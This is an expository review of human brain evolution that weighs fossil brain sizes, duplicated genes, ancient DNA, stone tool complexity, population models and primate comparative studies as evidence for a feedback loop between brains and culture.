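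Body size makes the result less certain. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* reports that brain growth in *Homo* was at first closely linked to larger bodies and became more independent of them only in the last 500,000 years. Of the 285 skulls that Püschel and colleagues used, 184 had no body mass estimate, so the team drew one at random from the range for the species, and in well-sampled species also took account of age and region. Random values would tend to hide any link between brain and body size within a species, so some of the growth the researchers attribute to brains alone could have accompanied larger bodies. But they obtained similar results when they filled the gaps another way, and brain size varies only weakly with body mass within living primate species, so body size is unlikely to explain all of that growth.

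### How unusual a long trend is

Hunt (2007), in *The relative importance of directional change, random walks, and stasis*, analysed fossil sequences from animals and microscopic organisms, including molluscs, mammals and foraminifera. According to slides from his course for the Paleontological Society, directional change was the best-supported pattern in 5% of 251 sequences, random walks in 49% and stasis in 46%. Ben‐Dor and Barkai note that more sensitive methods raise the directional share to 13%.

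They think the duration of the human trend is more unusual than its direction. Hunt suggested that directional episodes are either rare or too brief (under about 10,000 years) to show up in most deposits. Hominin brain size increased for roughly 200 times that long.

This makes the trend remarkable, but it is weak evidence for any particular cause. Researchers study hominin brains closely because those brains grew, so this series is not a random sample of the fossil record. Hunt's method also treats a whole sequence as one pattern, whereas Gingerich found two increases with a long pause between them. If the increases were separate events, theories need to explain two trends of 500,000 to 700,000 years each, which is still exceptionally long.

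### Hominins whose brains stayed small

Some hominins had the same early advantages as our ancestors, but their brains did not grow in the same way. *Quantum Leaps in Human Biocultural Evolution and the Relationship to Cranial Capacity*, an analysis of 193 fossils, finds that brains stayed close to 500 millilitres until about two million years ago. In *Paranthropus*, a group with huge jaws and teeth, brain size stayed flat until 1.4 million years ago. These hominins walked upright and had free hands, so those traits were not enough to start rapid brain growth.

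Two species of *Homo* also had small brains long after the expansion had begun. *Homo floresiensis* lived on the Indonesian island of Flores between about 100,000 and 50,000 years ago. It stood about a metre tall and had a brain of around 430 cm³. *Homo naledi*, from South Africa, had a brain of 465 to 610 cm³ and lived at the same time as Neanderthals and perhaps the first *Homo sapiens*.

*Homo floresiensis* may have descended from *Homo erectus*, whose brain averaged 969 millilitres in Miller and colleagues' data. If so, brain size in its lineage fell by more than half, perhaps because food on its island was too scarce to sustain a large brain. But it may instead have descended from an earlier hominin whose brain was already small, in which case the trend toward larger brains did not reverse.

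The behaviour of these species is relevant to the models in which more skills require more brain tissue. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* credits *Homo floresiensis* with sophisticated tools and perhaps navigation. But Adam Brumm and colleagues reported in 2006 that its tools resembled much older ones from the same island, which suggests a long toolmaking tradition with little improvement.

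Researchers disagree more sharply about *Homo naledi*. In 2023, Lee Berger and colleagues claimed that it buried its dead and engraved the walls of a cave. María Martinón-Torres and colleagues replied that the evidence established neither claim, because natural processes could have buried the bones and nobody had shown who made the marks or when. If Berger's team is right, complex behaviour required much less brain tissue than is assumed in the models of brains and culture. Either way, *Homo naledi* shows that a member of our genus could survive for a long time without a large brain.

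A runaway theory can accommodate both species, since the simulations by Muthukrishna and colleagues and by Piantadosi and Kidd had different outcomes depending on conditions or starting points. But the theory has to identify what kept these two species from crossing the threshold. Gingerich excluded them because they were clearly distinct from the lineage leading to modern humans. That is reasonable for tracing our ancestry, but a series chosen because it ends in large brains cannot show how often hominins evolved large brains.

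### Brain size and shape since the last ice age

Gingerich's series ends with a slight decrease. In 2021, Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues used nearly 1,000 skulls to argue that human brains began shrinking about 3,000 years ago. They compared people with ants, whose colonies divide up work, and suggested that people needed less brain tissue once groups stored and shared knowledge.

Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski reanalysed the data in 2022 and found no such reduction. More than half of the skulls in the data came from the past 100 years, leaving few from the period when the shrinkage supposedly began. They also argued that comparisons over such short periods should use samples from a consistent set of populations. DeSilva's group replied in 2023 that brains had shrunk since the ice age, though the timing and cause were still unresolved.

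Comparing the volume of fossil skulls directly with that of living brains overestimates how much the human brain has shrunk. Miller and colleagues list an endocranial volume of 1,478 millilitres for *Homo sapiens*, based on 66 fossils, but a volume of about 1,250 to 1,270 millilitres for the brains of living people. Part of this gap arises because the skull also contains membranes, blood vessels and fluid.

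Markov and Markov, as well as Muthukrishna and colleagues, offered explanations of the recent shrinkage in brain size, so their simulations lose that supporting evidence if the shrinkage did not happen. If it did happen, knowledge kept accumulating while brains became smaller, and brain size would be a poor guide to whether a loop involving culture was still running.

The brain also changed shape without growing. In 2018, Simon Neubauer, Jean-Jacques Hublin and Philipp Gunz compared the insides of 20 fossil *Homo sapiens* skulls with those of living people. The oldest skulls, from about 300,000 years ago, held brains as large as ours but longer and lower. Brain shape gradually became rounder and reached its present range between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago.

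Measuring brain volume alone would miss the rounding of the skull. This rounding overlaps in time with the spread of art and other symbolic objects, and it could reflect changes in particular brain regions. But researchers cannot infer language or social reasoning from skull shape, so the overlap does not establish a link between the rounding and these objects.

### Genes that affect the growing brain

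Several genes arose in the human lineage after it split from the chimpanzee lineage, when copying errors duplicated stretches of DNA. Three of them affect the cortex, the outer layer of the brain. Marta Florio, Wieland Huttner and colleagues described the effect of ARHGAP11B in 2015. Ian Fiddes, David Haussler and colleagues dated the NOTCH2NL genes in 2018, and Megan Dennis, Evan Eichler and colleagues dated SRGAP2C in 2012.

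| Gene | Approximate origin | Effect in experiments |
|---|---|---|
| ARHGAP11B | 5 million years ago | makes certain stem cells multiply, so the developing cortex produces more neurons |
| NOTCH2NL | 3 to 4 million years ago | delays the point at which stem cells turn into neurons, allowing more to form |
| SRGAP2C | 2.4 million years ago | slows the maturing of connections between neurons and increases their number |

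Experiments on other species support the idea that the genes matter. Michael Heide and colleagues reported in 2020 that fetal marmosets given ARHGAP11B developed a larger and more folded cortex. Ewoud Schmidt and colleagues reported in 2021 that mice with SRGAP2C had more connections within the cortex and learned to tell textures apart better than ordinary mice.

All three duplications happened before brain growth began about two million years ago, so the genes may have helped start it. But the date of a duplication does not show when the gene spread or began to have its present effect. ARHGAP11B's effect on stem cells, for example, comes from a later change to a single letter of its DNA. Neanderthals also had all three genes, so the genes cannot explain differences between Neanderthals and us.

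The three genes also give little evidence about whether abilities reinforced each other, because they affect the cortex broadly rather than any one ability. They help explain how a larger brain could develop, but not why natural selection favoured it.

### Selection in ancient DNA

Ancient DNA lets researchers follow changes in genes directly. In a 2024 preprint, Ali Akbari, David Reich and colleagues compared 8,433 people who lived in western Eurasia over the past 14,000 years with 6,510 people living today. They looked for variants that became steadily more or less common in ways that migration and chance could not explain, and found 347 places in the genome with strong evidence of selection.

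They also used polygenic scores to test traits that depend on many genes. Researchers calculate such a score by counting a person's copies of each genetic variant, multiplying each count by the variant's statistical association with the trait in living people, and adding up the results. Combinations of variants associated today with higher intelligence test scores, more years of schooling and higher household income became more common through selection.

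This does not establish that selection favoured intelligence. There were no schools in western Eurasia 10,000 years ago, and a variant linked to schooling today may have spread because it affected health, temperament or the age at which people had children. Akbari and colleagues caution that it is unclear which traits were advantageous in the past.

The scores have other weaknesses. Parents pass on genes but also create the home a child grows up in, so a variant may be associated with schooling partly through the parents' behaviour. Small differences in ancestry that coincide with differences in wealth or education can create false associations, and these errors can accumulate when thousands of variants are added together. The scores are also less accurate for populations that differ from the one researchers used to calculate them, which is a particular problem for people who lived thousands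 of years ago.

Even an accurate score would cover only the period after most of the brain's growth had ended. The oldest nuclear DNA from hominins, found at Sima de los Huesos in Spain, is about 430,000 years old. Both of Gingerich's growth phases had already begun by then, and a handful of genomes that old is far too few to show whether the frequencies of thousands of variants changed.

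## Stone tools and other traces of behaviour

Stone tools record more than 3 million years of human evolution, of which ancient DNA covers only the last part. Stone survives where wood and hide decay, and the scars on a flaked stone often show how its maker struck it and in what order. If toolmaking, social learning and larger brains drove one another, tools should have become harder to make as brains grew.

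### Counting the steps in a tool

Archaeologists can measure a tool's complexity by counting procedural units, the distinct kinds of step that went into making it. Each kind counts once, however often the toolmaker repeats it. Paige (2022), in *The Evolution of Stone Tool Traditions*, checked descriptions of 56 toolmaking sequences for 33 possible steps. In the table, "core" means the block of stone that yields the flakes.

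| Technology | Approximate age | Steps | Examples of the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldowan flakes from Gona, Ethiopia | 2.6 million years | 3 | holding the core in one hand, striking it with a hard hammer, turning it |
| Acheulean handaxes from Boxgrove, England | 500,000 years | 9 | thinning the tool, renewing its edge with a blow across it |
| Blades from Sujala, Finland | 10,000 years | 19 | shaping the core from several sides, pressing blades off it, trimming them |

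Neanderthal tools fall in between, at 9 to 13 steps. Some were made by the Levallois method, in which the toolmaker shapes the face of a core so that one further blow removes a flake of the planned form. Much of the shaping has no use until that final blow.

The count understates the complexity of hafted tools, which join a stone to a handle, because Paige's list includes trimming a stone's base into a tang and using asphalt, but not carving a shaft. A different measure, which Ben‐Dor and Barkai also use, counts the separate parts of a finished tool. A handaxe has one, while a spear with a stone point, a shaft and glue has three. According to *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture*, hafting, especially with glue, is extremely hard to learn just by watching.

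Counting steps also ignores how they depend on one another, as in the goals within goals that Stout described. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* counts four levels of nested actions in Oldowan flaking and six in Late Acheulean flaking. *Measuring hierarchical structure across hominid percussive tool-use sequences* also finds deeper nesting in Acheulean toolmaking, but it finds more rules per sequence in Oldowan toolmaking, so which of the two ranks as more complex can depend on the measure.

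The date of the main improvement depends on the measure too. Ben‐Dor and Barkai report that the length of cutting edge per unit weight of stone rose sharply between the Oldowan and the Middle Palaeolithic, the age of the Neanderthals, and then levelled off. The number of steps in making a tool barely changed until about 600,000 years ago. Blades shrank most sharply in the later periods, as people fitted small pieces into larger tools.

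### Which tools required cumulative culture

A long sequence of steps is evidence of cumulative culture if no individual could have worked it out alone. Paige used three comparisons to find out how long such a sequence must be. Chimpanzees crack nuts in two steps, using a hammer and an anvil. Chimpanzees in the Goualougo Triangle in the Republic of Congo take up to six steps to make and repair a brush-tipped stick for catching termites. In an experiment by Mark Moore and Yinika Perston, a knapper struck flakes from randomly chosen points on a core. This sometimes produced shapes like handaxes and prepared cores, in sequences of up to five steps.

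Paige and Perreault (2024) used similar comparisons in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*. Arizona State University's *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) reports that they added experiments with inexperienced knappers. All of these comparisons fell between one and six steps. The archaeological sample covered 62 sequences from 57 sites, according to ScienceAlert's *A critical boom in technology traced back more than half a million*. Scientific American's *Humans Started Passing Down Knowledge to Future Generations 600,000 Years Ago* reports that hominin tools took two to four steps to make until 1.8 million years ago, about four to seven until 600,000 years ago, and often more than ten after that. Paige and Perreault concluded that hominins relied on cumulative culture by at least 600,000 years ago.

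Two years earlier, Paige had argued that hominins depended on culture to pass on toolmaking about 1.8 million years ago. His evidence included a seven-step sequence from Nyabusosi in Uganda, one step more than the termite stick. The 2024 paper's date is 1.2 million years later because it is based on tools significantly more complex than its comparisons. The dates differ largely because of how much a single extra step should count.

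The sample is also spread very unevenly over time. Only 12 of Paige's 56 sequences are more than 770,000 years old, about one for every 210,000 years, compared with one for every 17,500 years since then. A complex tradition that lasted a few thousand years could easily be missing from the early part. The unevenness mainly affects the longest sequence in each period, because a bigger sample is more likely to include an extreme case. But the median also rose, from 5 steps to 10, which is harder to explain by sample size.

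Paige estimated a 90% probability that complexity began to rise faster between 740,000 and 40,000 years ago. When he allowed for errors in dates and counts and thinned out the recent sites to match the early ones, the range widened to cover almost the whole record, although dates in the last million years remained the most likely. He also counted the different kinds of tool and core at 1,195 sites and layers. The median rose from three before 800,000 years ago to five afterwards, and then to eight in the past 12,000 years. He found no clear date at which this increase sped up.

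Hominins could still have learned to make simple tools by copying one another. Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, found no gap between dated Oldowan sites in Africa long enough to suggest that hominins had lost the knowledge of toolmaking. But frequent reinvention would also leave a continuous record. Snyder, Reeves and Tennie (2022), in *Early knapping techniques do not necessitate cultural transmission*, object that earlier experiments, in which people learned to knap with help from others, did not prove that they needed the help. *Costs of Early Stone Toolmaking cannot Establish the Presence of Know-how Copying* considers the dangers, time and materials that toolmaking involved and finds only a weak case that Oldowan or even Early Acheulean toolmakers copied techniques.

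The simulations in which culture and brains grow together depend on a stock of skills copied from others. If early toolmakers worked out their techniques for themselves, toolmaking traditions could not have driven the first increase in brain size.

### Brains and tools out of step

A common objection to a feedback loop between brains and culture is that brains grew for more than a million years while tools hardly changed, and that cultural change sped up after brains had stopped growing. The table compares Gingerich's phases of brain growth with the step counts.

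| Years ago | Brain size | Steps per tool | Other developments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2–2.0 million | stable | 2–4 | Oldowan flaking |
| 2.0–1.5 million | grows | up to 7 | first Acheulean handaxes |
| 1.5–0.7 million | stable | up to 7 | clear evidence of fire |
| 700,000–10,000 | grows | 5–15 | Levallois cores, wooden spears, art |
| last 10,000 | stable or slightly smaller | 6–19 | farming, cities, writing |

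Brain size and tool complexity did not always increase together. Brains grew substantially between 2.0 and 1.5 million years ago, while the longest known toolmaking sequence gained only a few steps. In the past 10,000 years, technology has changed enormously but brains have not grown. Between those periods, the second phase of brain growth overlaps with the rise in tool complexity, as we would expect from a feedback loop. However, the estimated date of that rise is too uncertain to show whether it came before or after the brain growth.

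Better food could have allowed brains to grow, and complex tools could have followed once brains were large enough, without any feedback loop between the two. This explains the first phase well. It is also consistent with the later overlap, if richer diets or larger populations supported both larger brains and more complex tools.

A slow feedback loop could also have produced a long delay. If a group invents one technique per generation and loses a fixed share of those it has, its number of techniques levels off at one divided by that share.

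| Techniques lost per generation | Size of the stock |
|---|---|
| 10% | 10 |
| 5% | 20 |
| 2% | 50 |
| 1% | 100 |

Halving the loss from 10% to 5% adds 10 techniques, while halving it from 2% to 1% adds 50. Steady improvement in copying could therefore produce little visible change at first and much more later. But slow change in tools does not establish that copying was poor, because a group that copies faithfully but rarely invents anything will leave the same simple tools as a group that keeps reinventing them. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (Key, 2026) suggests that Oldowan and Acheulean tools stayed much the same because hominins taught and copied effectively.

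The culture in the loop might also have left few traces. Alex Mesoudi, who studies cultural evolution, told Scientific American that wooden structures, ropes or nets could have existed before 600,000 years ago and decayed. *Niche Construction, Cumulative Culture, and the Social Transmission of Expertise* argues that by the last 100,000 years of the Pleistocene, and probably earlier, people depended on broad expertise that included preparing hides and other soft materials. Social skills such as settling disputes leave even less behind. The weakness of this explanation is that a lack of evidence fits any theory about what has been lost. It can be tested where work on perishable materials leaves indirect traces, such as the microscopic wear on a stone edge from scraping hides or cutting wood.

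Finally, growth in ability could have switched from genetic to cultural change. People make many new tools by combining old ones, and 10 techniques allow 45 pairs, while 20 allow 190. A stock of knowledge can therefore speed up its own growth while brains stay the same size. *Late Acheulian stone-working by the riverbank* describes an early example from Jaljulia in Israel, where some handaxes also served as prepared cores, and interprets such objects as evidence of cumulative culture by the end of the Lower Palaeolithic. This switch would explain how knowledge grew over the past 10,000 years without brain growth. It would not explain why brains grew earlier, but it is compatible with an earlier loop that did involve brains.

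The possible feedback loop that fits the archaeological record least well is one that ran strongly from two million years ago and involved stone toolmaking throughout. A loop could still have become strong within the past 700,000 years.

### A revolution or a gradual build-up

Richard Klein proposed that a genetic change about 50,000 years ago caused the late acceleration. In *The Revolution That Wasn't* (2000), McBrearty and Brooks argued for a gradual build-up, using the earliest African date for each behaviour that archaeologists considered modern. Blades, grindstones and pigment processing went back about 280,000 years. Shellfish gathering and long-distance exchange followed around 140,000 years ago, then fishing, mining and bone tools roughly 100,000 years ago. A single mutation is hard to reconcile with behaviours that appeared at such different times.

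Klein replied that many of the early examples were rare or poorly dated, and that such behaviour became common only after 50,000 years ago. But rarity does not show that people lacked the ability. According to Key, toolmakers in southern Africa made Still Bay points, which were carefully flaked on both faces, between 77,000 and 70,000 years ago. People then stopped making them, although there is no sign that their brains had changed.

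Neanderthal tools also count against a late genetic change, at least for toolmaking. Paige compared six toolmaking sequences used by Neanderthals and their close relatives with 11 used by modern humans before 12,000 years ago. The medians were almost the same, at 10.5 and 10 steps. If both species inherited the ability from a common ancestor, the ability is more than 500,000 years old. With so few sequences, though, the comparison could have detected only a large difference. In the larger sample of tool kinds, modern humans had a median of 8 and the others 6.5. Paige calls this difference not significant, but he reports a p-value of 0.02, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05.

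### Population size and contact

If abilities did not change, the number of people sharing ideas might have. In 2004 Joseph Henrich modelled a population in which everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most learners fall short, but a few do better than their model by luck or ingenuity. In his equation

change in average skill = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Skill increases only when the number of people, N, is above e^(α/β − 0.577), where α is how far a typical learner falls short and β is how widely the results vary. This threshold is about 83 people for a fairly easy skill, with α five times β, and about 620 for a harder one, with α seven times β. A shrinking population would therefore lose its hardest skills first.

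Adam Powell, Stephen Shennan and Mark Thomas extended the model in 2009 to groups that exchange migrants, and found that contact between groups had much the same effect as increasing group size. Using genetic estimates of past populations, they calculated that Europe about 45,000 years ago, near the start of the Upper Palaeolithic, reached the same population density that sub-Saharan Africa had reached about 100,000 years ago. This would explain, without any genetic change, why similar behaviour appeared at different times in the two regions. However, the genetic estimates have wide margins of error, and some of the behaviours on McBrearty and Brooks's list are far older than 100,000 years.

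Henrich's main example was Tasmania. Rising seas separated it from Australia more than 10,000 years ago, and its population was perhaps 4,000 when Europeans arrived. The archaeologist Rhys Jones had found that Tasmanians stopped making bone tools and eating fish several thousand years ago. Critics answered that the Tasmanians may have had good reasons to stop, for example because seals and other animals provided more fat than fish. Dwight Read also questioned the assumption in Henrich's model that everyone can find and copy the most skilled person in the population.

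Studies of recent societies give mixed results. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd found in 2010 that, in a sample of ten societies in Oceania, larger populations had more kinds of fishing tool and more complex ones. Ben‐Dor and Barkai cite work by Mark Collard and colleagues in which different factors explained the toolkits of hunter-gatherers and those of small-scale food producers. In 2016 Krist Vaesen, Collard and others argued that population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity. *Complexity and technological evolution* raises a more basic objection, that studies cited as proof of growing complexity counted scientific contributions or traced inventions to earlier ones, neither of which measures complexity.

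Contact between people may matter more than total population. *The origins of human cumulative culture* argues that hunter-gatherers' mobility and ties beyond their kin created open networks in which families depended on each other. Such networks could produce their own runaway process if better techniques fed more people and larger populations preserved more techniques. This could happen without any change in mental abilities, so a late cultural explosion would not by itself be evidence that abilities reinforced each other.

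### New dates for old behaviour

Several finds in 2025 and 2026 showed that some behaviours began earlier than previously known. Emma Finestone and colleagues reported in 2025 that toolmakers at Nyayanga in Kenya brought good stone from up to 13 km away at least 2.6 million years ago, about 600,000 years earlier than the previous evidence for such transport. Fetching stone takes planning that a count of flaking steps doesn't measure, and these toolmakers did it before the brain began its main growth. Key notes that *Paranthropus* teeth lay with the tools, so the toolmakers may not have been our ancestors.

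In 2025, Ignacio de la Torre and colleagues described 27 bone tools from Olduvai Gorge in Tanzania. Toolmakers had flaked them 1.5 million years ago from the limb bones of large animals, including elephants and hippopotamuses. The oldest regularly made bone tools known before this find were about a million years younger. The find suggests that hominins could apply a stone-working technique to a new material by the end of the first phase of brain growth, so this phase was more eventful than stone tools alone indicate. It is unclear whether the tradition lasted.

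At Barnham in England, Rob Davis and colleagues found heated sediment, handaxes cracked by fire and two pieces of pyrite, a mineral that sparks when struck with flint. Pyrite is rare in the area, so people probably brought it there. Their 2025 report dates the site to about 400,000 years ago, while the previous oldest evidence of fire-making was about 50,000 years old. Key considers the use of fire certain by 780,000 years ago, but people can use a natural fire without knowing how to start one. Reliable fire could have increased the energy available from food during the second phase of brain growth. But that phase was already well under way 400,000 years ago, so fire-making would need to be much older to have started it.

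Archaeologists have also found older wooden tools. In 2026 Annemieke Milks and colleagues described two from Marathousa in Greece, about 430,000 years old. All these dates are minimum ages, because the first example of a behaviour is unlikely to survive and be found. Key estimates the true starting dates from the gaps in time between the oldest known sites. He puts the first flaked tools at about 3.9 million years ago, compared with 3.3 million for the oldest ones found. His estimate for the start of the Acheulean is 1.82 million years ago, only slightly before its oldest known sites. Further finds could therefore narrow the gap between early brain growth and complex behaviour, but they cannot explain why culture accelerated so late.

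### Language and mind-reading

Even when a trait fossilises, it can be hard to tell whether tools favoured the trait or the trait made the tools possible. Key thinks some of the best evidence for early feedback between bodies and culture comes from the hand. A small projection on the third metacarpal, a bone in the palm, steadies the hand during forceful work. The oldest example is 1.42 million years old, and the oldest Acheulean tools are about 1.75 million years old. There are too few older hand bones to show when the projection appeared, so we can't tell whether it evolved because people used heavy tools or was necessary for making them.

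Language and mind-reading do not fossilize, so researchers often infer them from tools. According to Emory University (2021), Dietrich Stout, Thierry Chaminade and Aldo Faisal filmed expert knappers making Oldowan flakes and Acheulean handaxes. Key reports that the later Acheulean sequences had a more complex "grammar" of actions, and takes this as a sign that toolmaking and language could have evolved together. But *The measurement, evolution, and neural representation of action grammars of human behavior* says the idea that such abilities have a single basis in the brain is controversial.

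The resulting dates can differ widely. Key suggests that language may have been necessary for the Acheulean to begin, which would make language about 1.8 million years old. He also takes Paige and Perreault's date for cumulative culture as evidence that complex language came much later, around 600,000 years ago. Both could be true if simple language came first, but both dates are based on tools. Researchers who date language by the appearance of complex tools will always find that the two appeared together, so the match cannot be evidence that one drove the other.

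Fossil ears provide some evidence about speech that does not depend on tools. In 2021 Mercedes Conde-Valverde and colleagues reconstructed the hearing of Neanderthals and found that it was tuned to about the same range of speech sounds as ours, while the hearing of older hominins from Sima de los Huesos in Spain was tuned to a narrower range. This supports the view that speech was becoming more important during the second phase of brain growth. It does not show whether Neanderthals had grammar, and there is no comparable fossil evidence for mind-reading.

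## Comparisons with other species

Researchers can watch living animals use their mental abilities, whereas archaeologists have to infer our ancestors' abilities from stone tools. If these abilities reinforced one another in our ancestors, they may have done so in other lineages too. Species that are stronger in one ability should then tend to be stronger in the others.

### Whether abilities rise together

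In *The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence*, Reader, Hager and Laland (2011) looked for this pattern in apes, monkeys and prosimians, the group that includes lemurs. They searched more than 4,000 articles from a 75-year period for reports of primates inventing new behaviour, learning from others, using tools or extracting hidden food. They took reports of deception from an earlier collection. They found at least one report for 62 species. Heavily studied species tend to have more reports of every behaviour, so the researchers adjusted each count for the number of articles about the species.

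All ten correlations between the five measures were positive, ranging from 0.51 to 0.74. A general factor, a statistical measure of how much scores rise and fall together, accounted for 65% of the variation. If the measures had been unrelated, it would have accounted for about 20%.

Related species often share a trait because their common ancestor had it, so ten clever species of macaque may represent a single evolutionary change. To correct for this, Reader and colleagues compared the differences that arose after lineages split. The factor's share fell to 53%, and innovation and deception were less strongly correlated with it. The pattern also held when they left out the great apes, whose intelligence observers may overestimate.

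High scores evolved separately at least four times, in capuchins, macaques, baboons and apes. Abilities have therefore risen together repeatedly, but only one branch of the apes developed anything like human intelligence. The scores of individual species are less reliable than the overall pattern. According to *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission in birds, non-human primates*, chimpanzees, bonobos, orangutans and capuchins account for 96% of recorded tool use by primates, so the tool-use scores of most other species depend on few or no reports.

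Laboratory tests avoid the biases of field reports. Deaner et al. (2006), in *Do some taxa have better domain-general cognition than others*, combined experiments on many primate genera and found that some, above all the great apes, did better across very different tasks. In 2007, Deaner and other colleagues found that absolute brain size predicted these differences better than brain size relative to body size. Scores from field reports correlate with the laboratory results at about 0.6, so the reports seem to reflect real differences in ability.

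A factor that accounts for differences between species may not account for differences between individuals within a species. In *The evolution of general intelligence* (2017), Judith Burkart, Michèle Schubiger and Carel van Schaik asked whether animals that do well at one task also do well at others. They concluded that general intelligence exists in some animals, including mice, and that this supports theories in which young animals build up their skills through social contact. David Shuker and colleagues replied that general intelligence is a statistical summary, which tells us little about how minds work or evolved. In 2020 Marc-Antoine Poirier and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.185 across 555 correlations between cognitive measures within animal species. If five measures had that average correlation, a general factor would account for about 35% of their variation.

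### Three ways to get the same correlation

The ten correlations in the primate data average 0.6. A feedback loop could produce an average that high, but so could a common cause or a one-way link. The table applies the two-ability equations to tool use and social learning, with links a and b. In the last two rows, outside influences on the two abilities vary independently and by the same amount between species.

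| Arrangement | Gain | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron number affects both abilities, and correlates with each at 0.77 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Tool use promotes social learning, with no link back (a = 0, b = 0.75) | 0 | 0.6 |
| Each promotes the other (a = b = 0.33) | 0.11 | 0.6 |

We therefore cannot work out the gain from the correlation. Even if an evenly balanced loop produced the whole correlation, the gain would be only 0.11, because stronger links would push the correlation closer to one. Counts of published reports are noisy, and noise lowers the measured correlation, so the true gain in this case could be higher.

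Neuron number is a plausible common cause because extra neurons might help with every kind of task. Reader and colleagues found much the same pattern after they adjusted for relative brain volume, which suggests that unusually large brains are not the only cause. But this adjustment doesn't rule out neuron number, because two species with equally large brains for their bodies can have very different numbers of neurons.

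### Brain size and ways of life

If brains and culture drove each other's evolution, members of larger-brained species should also learn more from one another. Muthukrishna and colleagues compared their simulations with earlier data on primates, in which brain size and social learning had a correlation of 0.69. Correcting for shared ancestry reduced the correlation to 0.36, and the share of variation in social learning that brain size accounted for fell from 48% to 13%.

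In the simulations, the correlation was 0.72 among species that learned mostly from others and −0.23 among those that learned mostly alone. The simulations matched real primates less closely on other traits. Brain size and the length of the juvenile period have a correlation of 0.61 in real primates, but only 0.17 in the simulated social learners. The simulated correlations also depend on the range of settings the researchers tried.

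In *Coevolution of cultural intelligence, extended life history, sociality, and brain size* (2017), Street, Navarrete and colleagues made the most direct argument for a loop from such comparisons. They found that large brains and heavy reliance on social learning had both evolved alongside social living and long lives. They considered this consistent with a process in which these traits promoted culture, which then drove further increases in brain size and lifespan.

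The analysis used body weights to calculate brain size relative to body size, and some of those weights were wrong. Street, Navarrete and colleagues (2019) repeated the analysis with corrected weights in *Correction* and no longer found support for links between relative brain size and social learning, lifespan or group size. Markov and Markov had cited all three links as support for their theory. Between 9% and 17% of the estimates for these links had the wrong sign, compared with 0.5% for the link between lifespan and social learning, which was still supported. Larger-brained primates also still had longer juvenile periods. But a loop between brains and culture requires a link between brain size and social learning, which now has only weak support.

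#### Fruit or companions

Other researchers have looked for the pressures that made some primates' brains larger than others'. The social brain hypothesis, associated with Robin Dunbar, is that larger groups required larger brains to keep track of relationships. In 2017 Alex DeCasien and colleagues compared more than 140 primate species and reported that diet predicted brain size but group size did not. Fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters, perhaps because fruit is harder to find or because it supplies more energy.

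Such results depend heavily on the data. In *Re-evaluating the link between brain size and behavioural ecology in primates*, Powell, Isler and Barton compared two datasets on how primates live. When they used the same species and brain volumes with both, diet predicted brain size in one dataset and home range size predicted it in the other. Group size clearly predicted brain size only in the small set of species that earlier studies had used. The results vary partly because behaviour varies within species. In a single population of yellow baboons, for example, groups ranged from 8 to 44 animals.

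Body size also leaves little variation in brain size for other features to explain. In the two full collections, body size alone accounted for 77% and 73% of the variation, and adding five features of ecology and social life raised these figures to 80% and 75%.

*Whatever you want* (Wartel, Lindenfors and Lind, 2019) tested every combination of six possible predictors in 40 species, always controlling for body weight. Each predictor appeared in 32 combinations, and the table shows in how many of them it was statistically significant.

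| Predictor | Whole brain | Neocortex |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit in the diet | 26 | 0 |
| Lifespan | 26 | 6 |
| Number of females in the group | 4 | 32 |
| Rate of innovation | 0 | 0 |

Researchers who measured the whole brain would usually conclude that fruit mattered, while those who measured the neocortex, its folded outer layer, would conclude that female companions did. Wartel and colleagues could also reverse both of DeCasien's results. The effect of fruit was no longer statistically significant when they used updated data on diet and behaviour, and the effect of group size became significant when they used different brain measurements.

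Later studies have found some support for both the dietary and social explanations of primate brain size. In *Why big brains?*, all of the best models included diet, but there was also evidence that two measures of social life were related to brain size. In *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*, brains became relatively smaller when lineages switched from fruit to leaves, and relatively larger when their social systems became more complex. The latter paper attributes some of the earlier disagreement to the choice of species.

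#### Tests of single links

A few studies come closer to testing a single link. For the theories of brains and culture to hold, animals that are better at learning from others must leave more offspring. *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?* cites what appears to be the only relevant evidence, a finding that yearling female baboons' foraging skill around the time of weaning predicted their lifetime reproductive success. The paper takes this as evidence against culture as the main influence because most learning from companions should happen later, although the infants could already have learned from their mothers.

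Orangutans provide some evidence that social learning can favour the evolution of better individual thinking. Wild orangutans on Sumatra are more sociable than those on Borneo and have more chances to learn from each other. In 2016 Sofia Forss and colleagues tested both species in zoos, where they live under similar conditions, and the Sumatran ones were better at solving problems. The difference could also reflect the food supply, which is less reliable on Borneo.

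### How far the human brain stands out

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel counts neurons by turning brain tissue into a liquid in which the cell nuclei are evenly spread. In 2009 she and her colleagues reported that the human brain has about 86 billion neurons, close to the number expected in a primate brain of that size. In rodents, neurons get bigger as brains do, so a rodent brain with 86 billion neurons would weigh tens of kilograms. Primate neurons stay about the same size, so a large primate brain contains far more neurons than a rodent brain of the same size would.

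Herculano-Houzel calls the human brain a scaled-up primate brain. Miller and colleagues found that it is 238% larger than expected for our body size. These findings are compatible because Herculano-Houzel compared the brain's number of neurons with its volume, not with body size. If human ancestors gained more of the usual primate brain tissue, many abilities could have improved at once without any of them creating selection for the others. But her neuron counts do not show why selection kept adding tissue, and a runaway process could have been the reason.

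In 2024 Chris Venditti, Joanna Baker and Robert Barton compared brain and body size in about 1,500 mammal species. Among larger mammals, brain size rises less steeply with body size than researchers had assumed. After allowing for this, Venditti and his colleagues found a lasting trend towards relatively larger brains in only three orders of mammals. The trend was strongest in primates, and fastest on the line leading to humans. According to the University of Reading's announcement, the human rate was more than 20 times that of other mammals.

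This rate is exceptional for a mammal, but selection can change brains much faster. In 2013 Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues bred guppies for large or small brains relative to body size, and after two generations the relative brain sizes of the two groups differed by about 9%. Females with larger brains did better on a test of number learning, but the large-brained fish had smaller guts and fewer young. A runaway process could have sustained the human increase, but the primate trend suggests that part of the cause predates hominins, and therefore language and stone tools.

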